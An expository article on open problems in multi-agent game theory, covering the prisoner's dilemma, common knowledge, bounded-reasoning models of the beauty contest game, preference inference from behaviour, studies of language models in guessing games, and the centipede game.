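# Open foundational problems in multi-agent systems: modelling other agents' rationality and establishing reliable cooperation

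## Rational choice, common knowledge and the prisoner's dilemma

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers act in the same environment, and each one's results depend partly on what the others do. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs, such as bidders in an auction, drivers at a junction or trading algorithms in a market. Game theory is the mathematical study of such settings and the source of most of the vocabulary for them. Two of its foundational problems remain open. The first is what an agent should assume about how well the others reason, when they are trying to predict it in turn. The second is what could make agents with separate interests cooperate reliably, even when they could gain by cheating.

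### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent how much a player wants an outcome for any reason, including generosity. A player who is unsure what the others will do can calculate a strategy's expected utility by weighting each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. Game theorists call a player rational if the player chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility given their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

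The best-known game grew out of an experiment. In early 1950 the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added a story about prison sentences, to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. Without the story, two players, Ann and Bob, each choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

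| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability $p$. On average, cooperating earns her $2p$ and defecting earns her $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting earns 1 more whatever $p$ is, so Ann doesn't need to predict what Bob will do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Bob is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. A game in which all players do better if all cooperate, but each is tempted not to, is called a social dilemma.

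A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, because in any other outcome at least one player would gain by switching to defection.

The dominance argument holds only for players who think that the others' choices do not depend on their own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out. If Ann believes that Bob will match whatever she does, she is comparing a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1, and cooperation is better. Independence is a natural assumption for two strangers in separate rooms, but less natural for two copies of one program.

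### Forecasts of forecasts

The one-shot dilemma is unusually simple to reason about because each player has a dominant strategy, which most games lack. The economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Ann and Bob each want to go to whichever floor the other chooses. Ann's best floor depends on where Bob goes, which depends on where he expects her to go, which depends on where he thinks she expects him to go, and so on. The payoffs don't end this regress, because all floors are equally good if both choose the same one.

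A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If $K(E)$ is the event that everyone knows $E$, then $E$ is common knowledge when $K(E)$, $K(K(E))$, $K(K(K(E)))$ and so on all hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think nobody else knows, but once one of them says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

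The extra levels can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, diners at a barbecue cannot see their own faces, and only Ann and Bob have sauce on theirs. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. The diners already knew what the cook announced, since each of them could see at least one messy face. At the first ring nobody moves. Ann now reasons that if her own face were clean, Bob would have seen no sauce anywhere, concluded that he was the messy one, and wiped his face. He did not, so she wipes hers at the second ring, and Bob, reasoning the same way, wipes his. Before the announcement Ann could not have reasoned this way, because she did not know that Bob knew there was a messy face.

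A public announcement easily creates common knowledge, but messages sent over a channel that sometimes loses them do not. The electronic mail game formalizes this failure.

### What common knowledge of rationality settles

Suppose it is common knowledge between Ann and Bob what the payoffs are and that both of them are rational. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies they could then play. A rational player never uses a strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do, so the first step is to delete all such strategies. A player who knows that the others are rational expects them to use only the remaining strategies, so the next step is to delete any strategy that is no longer a best response to any belief about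 those. This continues until no more strategies can be deleted, and those that remain are called rationalizable. With two players, the procedure amounts to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies.

A small game from the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic game theory shows both the power of the procedure and where it gives out:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
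| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Ann picks the row and Bob the column. Left gives Bob a higher payoff than Right in every row, so Bob will not play Right. Bottom is a good choice for Ann only if Bob plays Right, so she rules it out once she knows that Bob is rational. Four cells remain, and no more strategies can be eliminated. Ann may play Top because she expects Left, while Bob plays Centre because he expects Middle. Both expectations can be justified. Bob, for example, expects Middle because he thinks Ann expects Centre, which she might well do if she thought he expected Middle. They each get 1 because both guessed wrong, even though both are rational and their rationality is common knowledge.

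In some games, far more choices are rationalizable. In one that Bernheim attributes to Mark Machina, two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1. Yet a player can justify naming 1,000 by expecting the opponent to name 1,001, which the opponent can justify by expecting 1,002, and so on without contradiction. In another of Bernheim's examples, each player gets 3 at the sole Nash equilibrium. If they instead try to outguess each other using the other rationalizable strategies, and are equally good at it, each gets 3.5 on average, so they might both prefer to avoid the equilibrium.

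Deleting dominated strategies once eliminates cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither player needs to know anything about the other. In other games, common knowledge of rationality rules out some strategies and leaves a choice among the rest. Bernheim wrote that "the question is one of psychology, not rationality" when one player wonders whether another will follow the conventional equilibrium. He also doubted that real agents check their beliefs through enough levels for the theory of unlimited reasoning to describe them well.

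### What Nash equilibrium needs on top

Ann and Bob missed each other in the three-by-three game because their beliefs did not fit together. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) identified conditions under which two players' beliefs do fit together. They proved that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the players' conjectures (each player's probability distribution over what the other will do) are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

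The proof starts with any action that Bob thinks Ann might play. Bob knows that Ann is rational, what her payoffs are, and what she expects him to do. So the action must be a best response to what she expects, or he would give it no probability. The same holds for Ann's conjecture about Bob. Each conjecture therefore puts weight only on best responses to the other, which is the definition of equilibrium. In the three-by-three game, this rules out the bad guess. If Ann knew that Bob expected Middle, she would know that he would play Centre, and she could not go on expecting Left.

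The players' conjectures about each other's choices are what is in equilibrium here. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. On Aumann and Brandenburger's reading, this probability describes the opponent's uncertainty about the player's choice, so neither player has to choose at random.

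The two-player theorem does not require common knowledge of rationality, only that each player knows the other is rational. Each must also know the other's beliefs, which rationality alone does not guarantee. With three or more players, the players must share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. No finite number of levels of knowledge is enough. Aumann and Brandenburger show this with a third player, Matt, who watches Rowena and Colin play matching pennies and can take a sure 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should decline it. They construct a case in which everyone knows everyone's conjectures and the rationality of all three is common knowledge, but Matt's private information leads him to assign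 a match a probability of three-quarters. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it.

To show how a player could know what another expects, Aumann and Brandenburger describe a car buyer who has seen the customer statistics that the salesman relies on, though they do not make too much of the example. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players can also reach an equilibrium by luck or habit. Critics object that players who choose simultaneously are, by the definition of the game, ignorant of each other's choices. In some coordination problems, players can use a shared history or culture to predict each other's choices, but this helps less when two agents have never met.

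Even players who are determined to play an equilibrium may face several. In a game where two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and nothing otherwise, there is an equilibrium at High, another at Low and a third in mixed strategies. The problem of equilibrium selection is to work out which one will occur.

### Playing the dilemma again and again

Nothing so far helps Ann and Bob cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where better knowledge only confirms that both will defect. Repeating the game does help. Suppose that after every round they play another with probability $\delta$, and that both use a strategy game theorists call grim trigger, which is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever.

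If both keep to it, Ann expects $2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2/(1-\delta)$. If she defects now, she gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Ann gains one point today by defecting and loses one point in each later round. The expected number of later rounds reaches one when $\delta$ is one half, so a relationship that lasts two rounds on average is enough to sustain cooperation. Bob's threat is credible because once he has started defecting for good, Ann can do no better than defect as well.

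In the repeated game, it matters that the players don't know which round is last. If they know, both defect in the final round. Cooperating in the round before then can't win cooperation in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument is called backward induction, and the centipede game is used to examine it closely.

Grim trigger is one case of a general result, the folk theorem. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In the dilemma it is 1, because a player facing constant defection can still defect. The folk theorem states that if the players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax value is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the infinitely repeated game. In the basic proof, as in grim trigger, players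 follow an agreed pattern and hold any deviator to the minimax value forever. But punishing may hurt the punishers, who would then prefer not to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, dealt with this by making punishments temporary and threatening to punish anyone who fails to carry them out. Their version holds for two players, and for more under a mild technical condition.

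The theorem explains how cooperation can survive among selfish agents, but it supports many other outcomes equally well. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has Bob always cooperating while Ann defects in two rounds out of every five. She averages 2.4 per round and he averages 1.2. If they are patient enough, Bob accepts this because refusing would reduce his average to 1. The problem of equilibrium selection therefore returns, with many more equilibria to choose from.

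Earlier economists had noticed that cooperation can last through most of a long game with a known end if each player suspects, even slightly, that the other might not be rational in the standard sense. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the outcome depends on what kind of irrationality the players suspect. A theorist can approximate any outcome that the folk theorem allows by varying the kind of irrationality, even while keeping its probability arbitrarily small. Tiny differences in how players model each other can therefore determine whether they cooperate.

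### Two questions and three ways of attacking them

A model of another agent's rationality has to cover what the agent wants, what it believes, and how well it acts on those wants and beliefs. These are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. Bob may defect because he has exactly the payoffs in the table, because he prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome but expects Ann to defect, or because he pressed the wrong button. Ann's best reply in the next round is different in each case.

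Reliable cooperation is a separate problem, as two of the examples above show. In the one-shot dilemma, Ann can predict Bob perfectly and still get a payoff of 1. In the department store, she and Bob have no conflict of interest but may still fail to meet. Reliable cooperation has to withstand temptation, error and unfamiliar partners. Grim trigger handles temptation well but copes badly with error and unfamiliar partners. If each player defects by accident in one round out of a hundred, permanent punishment will more likely than not have been triggered by the thirty-fifth round. Grim trigger also does nothing for a player whose new partner expects a different equilibrium.

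Game theorists mostly assume a standard of rationality, derive the equilibria, and then look for changes to the game, such as repetition or binding commitments, that make cooperation an equilibrium. Logicians and some computer scientists ask what agents could prove or compute about each other if one could inspect another's decision procedure, which is possible for programs but largely not for people. A learning-based approach lets agents adjust to what they observe instead of requiring them to work out the answer beforehand. But Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no adjustment rule meeting a minimal set of conditions leads players to Nash equilibrium in every game.

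## Guessing two thirds of the average: how rational are the others?

Each person in a large group writes down a number between 0 and 100. Whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, and those who tie share it. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this game has no strategy that is best whatever the others do, so each player has to judge how the others think. Economists call it the beauty contest game, after a passage in which John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition to guess which faces others will find most beautiful.

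The average cannot exceed 100, so two thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and no guess above 66.7 can do better than 66.7. A player who expects the others to see this can lower the ceiling to 44.4, and one who expects them to make that second reduction too can lower it to 29.6. After $n$ steps the ceiling is $100 \times (2/3)^n$, which falls below 1 at the twelfth step. Under common knowledge of rationality the steps continue without end, so the ceiling falls to 0.

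Everyone naming zero is also the only Nash equilibrium. In any other case, the highest number that anyone might name is more than two thirds of the average, so whoever names it would do better with a smaller one.

The elimination argument requires slightly more than rationality in Bernheim and Pearce's sense. If everyone else named 100, then 80 would win, so 80 is a best response to one far-fetched belief and their procedure would keep it. But 66.7 would also win then, and it wins in other cases where 80 loses. This means that 66.7 weakly dominates 80, and the elimination argument assumes that players avoid weakly dominated choices.

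### How people play

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which people played the game for money. Groups of 15 to 18 sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). The target was two thirds of the average in four of the groups, with 67 people in all, and half or four thirds of the average in other groups.

In the first round of the two-thirds sessions, nobody chose 0. The average was 36.7, so the best guess was about 25. One person in ten chose a number above 67, which had almost no chance of winning. In the sessions where the target was half or two thirds of the average, almost half of the guesses were close to what a player would get by starting at 50 and multiplying by the target fraction once or twice (33 or 22 when the fraction is two thirds). No more than a tenth of the players went beyond two multiplications.

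Nagel established that people start from 50 partly through the sessions with a multiplier of four thirds. The median first guess in those sessions was 66, close to four thirds of 50. Eliminating numbers from 100 down would not explain this guess, because that method rules out no numbers when the multiplier is greater than 1.

Players saw all the numbers after each round, and their guesses fell. By the fourth round, the median in the two-thirds sessions was between 3 and 10. Nagel found little sign that people had learned to reason more deeply. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, was still two steps, so people were mostly applying the same amount of reasoning to a lower starting number.

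### Three models of limited reasoning

In a level-k model, a level-0 player does not think about the others at all and names 50 on average. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. The guess at level $k$ is

$$x_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which gives 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 0 to 3. In a small group a player's own number also shifts the average, so with 16 players the exact answer at level 1 is 32.6. Nagel saw no indication that anyone tried to work this out.

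Deep thinkers in this model are badly wrong about other people. A level-10 player names 0.9, in the belief that the whole room is at level 9. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, gave deeper thinkers better beliefs. In their model, a player who takes $k$ steps still thinks that everyone else takes fewer, but knows in what proportions those shallower players occur. If $f(h)$ is the true share of players who take $h$ steps, the $k$-step player believes that the share is

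$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)} \quad \text{for } h < k.$$

Camerer and colleagues modelled the true shares of players who reason $k$ steps with the Poisson distribution, $f(k) = e^{-\tau}\tau^k/k!$, whose only parameter, $\tau$, is the average number of steps. This distribution makes very deep thinkers rare, which fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory. The median estimate of $\tau$ in 24 data sets from the guessing game was 1.61, and they suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for other games.

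When $\tau$ is 1.5, there are three one-step players for every two zero-step players. A two-step player therefore expects an average of $0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 33.3 = 40$, and names 26.7.

| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Share of players if $\tau = 1.5$ | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 22% | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 25% | 26.7 |
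| 3 | 14.8 | 13% | 23.9 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, no player guesses below about 22, however many steps of reasoning they take. The beliefs of very deep thinkers approach the true mix of players, whose average guess is about 33.5, and two thirds of that is 22.3.

In both models, everyone above the bottom level maximises perfectly on the basis of mistaken beliefs. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, does the opposite. Its players have accurate beliefs about how the others behave, mistakes included, but make mistakes of their own. In the usual version, a player whose expected payoff from action $a$ is $u(a)$ chooses it with probability

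$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how precisely the player chooses. At 0 the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the player comes closer to always picking the best action. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, a player cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$, which is 27% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 5% when it is 3. Mistakes that lower the player's payoff more are rarer. In the guessing game a mistake can only push a guess above 0, so players who allow for each other's mistakes have a reason to guess above 0 too.

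The two-player version of the game separates doubts about others' rationality from failures in a player's own reasoning. With two players, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so a player who chooses 0 cannot lose, whatever the other player chooses. The cognitive hierarchy model therefore predicts that everyone who reasons at all will choose 0. Camerer and colleagues report that more people choose 0 with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts. Evidently, some people fail to choose 0 because they have not understood the game, not because they doubt their opponents.

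### The best guess depends on the crowd

Suppose Ann understands the full argument for choosing 0. If she thinks half the players will choose at random and the other half will reason one step, she expects an average of $(50 + 33.3)/2 = 41.7$ and should choose 27.8. If the room is full of game theorists and she expects nine in ten of them to choose 0 and the rest to choose at random, she expects an average of 5 and should choose 3.3. Even a few players choosing at random are enough to make 0, the equilibrium choice, a losing one.

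Ann can use the models to choose a number once she knows the levels of the people around her, or the right value of $\tau$ or $\lambda$. Camerer and colleagues found that values of $\tau$ between 1 and 2 account for results in nearly a hundred games, so average depth is fairly stable. This is much more useful for predicting a crowd than a single opponent, whose depth can change with who else is playing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which more people chose 0 against large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) than against other people. Most of those who chose 0 against the language models said they expected them to reason all the way to 0. Strong strategic reasoners were especially common in this group. A guess of 22 may therefore come from someone who can manage only two steps, or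 from someone who could go much further but thinks the others can't.

Level 0 is another weak point, because every higher level depends on where the reasoning starts, and the theory does not specify that. Researchers sometimes try to find the starting point by having people play in teams and reading their messages to each other. The coding guide in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) includes sample messages that start from about 50, from 60 and from 90. A guess of 40 is one step from 60 and two steps from 90, so researchers cannot infer a player's level from the guess alone.

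Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game with simultaneous moves if the theorist is free to choose how the errors are distributed. The formula with a single $\lambda$ rules out some patterns, but only because it assumes a particular distribution of errors. A good fit is therefore evidence for quantal response only to the extent that independent evidence supports that assumption.

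Ann could also watch her opponents for many rounds, but she would then need a way to learn strategies that may be changing. In games where players move in turn, she has to decide what to conclude from a move that her model ruled out.

### When the goals are unknown too

The players described so far all wanted to win, but some of Nagel's players wanted something else, and an observer who saw only their numbers would have taken them for poor reasoners. In the last two rounds of the four-thirds sessions, 100 was the best answer, and most people gave it. Some of those who didn't explained that they were trying to bring the average back down, or that the prize would be split among too many people to make the obvious answer worth giving.

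Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can work out both an agent's goals and its rationality from behaviour alone. They represent the goals by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns any reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees the behaviour $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. They make the task as easy as they can by supposing that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

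Suppose Bob always takes A when he could have B. He may be rational and prefer A. He may prefer B but be anti-rational, always taking what he likes least. Or he may be indifferent and take A out of habit.

The same three explanations fit any behaviour. If the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, the agent is perfectly rational. If the sign of that reward is reversed and the planner minimises it, the behaviour is the same but the agent is perfectly anti-rational. If the reward is always 0 and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward, the agent is acting from habit. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

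Ann can predict Bob without choosing between these explanations, since they agree on everything he will do, but she needs to choose if she wants to offer him something in return for his cooperation. She should offer A if he is rational and B if he is anti-rational. If he is indifferent, neither will interest him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an observer does on an agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

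When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not help. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits Bob. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives Bob's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three artificial explanations. Hence

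$$K(\text{artificial explanation}) \leq K(\text{simplest explanation}) + c,$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The true explanation, whatever it is, also has a mirror image with the signs of both the goals and the planner reversed, and reversing them takes very little code. A preference for simplicity therefore can't even tell Bob's real goals from their exact opposite.

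Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true explanation of a human is much more complex than the artificial ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They call this a conjecture and do not prove it. Their main reason is that human biases are full of detail. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing a high, unrelated number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation would have to include such facts. One could reply that the shortest program for Bob's behaviour might work by computing his goals and then his plans. The true explanation would then be only slightly more complex than that program, but this would only make it about as simple as the artificial ones.

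### What an observer can assume

Watching Bob in more environments does not help Ann work out what he wants if she is also unsure of his rationality, because each of the three explanations already accounts for everything he would do in any environment. If she knew he was rational, watching him in many different environments would resolve much of her uncertainty.

Some researchers have instead assumed particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated people's preferences and the strength of the bias together. This works for people who have those biases and no others that matter. Others have tried to learn the biases from data. In one attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, the planner starts as nearly rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The near-rational starting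 point keeps the planner away from the anti-rational explanation, which fits the behaviour just as well.

All these methods depend on what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which nobody can derive from observation. People clearly make some, because they constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree. Such assumptions easily rule out the absurd explanations, so the practical question is how accurate they have to be.

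*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for the common assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. One assumption is that the agent always acts optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that the agent chooses actions according to the quantal response formula, with an action's long-run value in place of its immediate payoff.

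An observer who assumes that an agent is optimal has no guarantee of inferring the right goals if the agent departs from optimality in any way. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the agent's best course of action, provided that the agent takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. But to recover how the agent ranks all the alternatives, the observer needs the formula to be exactly right, apart from the value of $\lambda$. Random slips are therefore fairly harmless, but a bias that makes the agent usually choose the worse option in some situation is not.

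Some errors that matter are much less conspicuous than a bias. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between true and inferred goals from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action the same way. They prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they regard as very large.

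Suppose, for example, that Bob's goals might include a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 when he leaves it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty amounts to 900 when he enters, so the two cancel out and Bob behaves as he would without them. An observer who believes the factor is 0.9 therefore can't tell whether his goals include the pair. If the factor is really 0.91, the penalty amounts to 910, and goals that include the pair give entering the room a net penalty of 10, which may outweigh everything Bob actually cares about. A larger reward and penalty would make the mistake larger.

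Skalse and Abate proved similar results for small errors in the observer's beliefs about what actions lead to, and for small errors in the observed behaviour itself. These are worst-case results, so they show that inference isn't guaranteed to succeed, but not that it usually fails. Limiting the possible goals in advance might exclude the harmful cases, as Skalse and Abate point out, but an observer who knows nothing about the true goals might exclude those too.

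### Language models in the guessing game

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the two-thirds game. Each model guessed 50 times for each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which typically guessed 50 whoever the opponents were.

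Twenty is a good guess against people. Camerer and colleagues put the usual group average between 20 and 35, which makes the target 13 to 23. The models may have reached that guess by reasoning or learned the results of this much-studied game from their training text.

Naming 0 against other AI models is harder to defend. Kim's models did not play each other, but pooling the answers they gave for AI opponents gives an average of roughly 9, so the best guess would have been about 6. Most of the models that named 0 did the mathematics correctly but misjudged what the other models would guess.

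Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness. The most direct comparison, between "other AI models" and models "like you", shows only a small difference, with a median of 0 in both cases and averages less than two points apart. The large gap between humans and AI could arise in any system that associates AI with faultless calculation, even one without a model of itself.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the two-player game, in which guessing 0 never loses, so a model can score well without predicting what its opponent will do. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked models to state their beliefs, desires and intentions before guessing. The smaller models stated ones that were inconsistent with each other, which led to poor guesses. What such a model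 expects of the other players is therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that a language model recognises the type of game it is playing, adopts a depth of reasoning associated with that type, and keeps to it for the whole game. If so, an opponent could predict the model fairly easily in familiar games, but the model would respond poorly to a familiar-looking game in which an important detail had been changed.

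Because the guessing game is so well known, choices between gambles are a better test of how language models expect people to behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 such problems for which they had real people's answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

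Among the 2024 models in this experiment, greater capability mostly brought predictions closer to perfect rationality without making them much more accurate. Llama 3 70B's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the higher-payout rule, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.94, but both models' predictions correlated with people's actual choices at about 0.61.

Psychologists have found that people make a similar error about each other, interpreting others' choices as if the choosers were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. Liu and colleagues also had the models infer what someone likes from what they chose, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants. A developer who tested a model by asking people whether its inferences about human behaviour seemed sensible could therefore find almost complete agreement and miss the error.

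## The centipede game: what follows if everyone is known to be rational

In the guessing game, everyone chooses at once. When players move in turn, one may see the other make a move no rational player would make, and then has to decide what to expect next. Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981, and game theorists and philosophers have since used it to argue about that situation.

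In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play the game for money. Their four-move version starts with piles of 40 cents and 10 cents. Ann moves first and can either take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves Bob the smaller one, or pass. Each pass doubles both piles and gives the other player the same choice.

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
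| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

### Reasoning back from the last move

At move 4 Bob can take $3.20 or pass and get $1.60, so he takes. Ann can foresee this at move 3, where she gets $1.60 by taking and 80 cents by passing, so she takes. By the same reasoning, Bob takes at move 2 to get 80 cents rather than 40, and Ann takes at move 1 to get 40 cents rather than 20. Together they get 50 cents out of a possible $8.

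Suppose Ann passes anyway. Whether Bob should now take his 80 cents depends on what she would do at move 3. The argument above implies that she would take, because she is rational, but it also implies that a rational Ann would never have passed. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, give two ways for Bob to explain her move. Either she made a mistake, or she does not believe that he is both rational and aware of how she would play. In both cases rationality is no longer common knowledge, although the argument assumed that it was.

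A little doubt is enough to change Bob's best move. If taking now is worth $x$ to a player, passing is worth $x/2$ if the other player takes next, and $4x$ if the other player passes and the first player then takes the larger pile. With a probability $q$ that the other player passes, passing is better when

$$4xq + \tfrac{x}{2}(1-q) > x, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

So Bob should pass if he thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that Ann will pass again. If Ann expects Bob to reason this way when her pass surprises him, she does better to pass at move 1, so her pass was not a mistake.

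### Does the conclusion follow?

Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. His theorem requires what he calls substantive rationality, meaning that each player would choose well at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. Balkenborg and Winter found in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that players only have to know that the others are rational at later decision points. Bob can interpret Ann's pass however he likes, as long as he is sure that she will take at move 3. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta proved Aumann's theorem in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, so anyone who disputes the result has to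 reject one of its premises.

Ken Binmore rejects the premise that Bob would still expect rational play after seeing Ann pass. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he restates his 1987 claim that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward-induction strategies once somebody had departed from them. Philip Reny challenged a related premise in *Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information* (1993), proving that in most games of this kind, including the centipede, the players cannot have a common belief in rationality throughout the game, even if they have one at the start.

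Aumann considers such objections unsound, but his *On the Centipede Game* (1998) also gives a proof that avoids them by considering only the moves that players actually reach. Suppose common knowledge of rationality allowed play to get past move 1, and the furthest it could ever get was move 3. Both players would know this from the start, so Bob would know at move 2 that Ann was going to take at move 3, and he would do better to take at move 2. If he passes, he has chosen irrationally at a move he actually reached, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning excludes every other stopping point after move 1.

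This proof works because Bob still knows at move 2 everything he knew at the start. Knowledge in Aumann's sense is always true, so a player never has to give any of it up. Aumann warns that a belief held with probability 1 is not enough. Players who merely believe that the others are rational can find out that they were wrong. Binmore (2012) accepts in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

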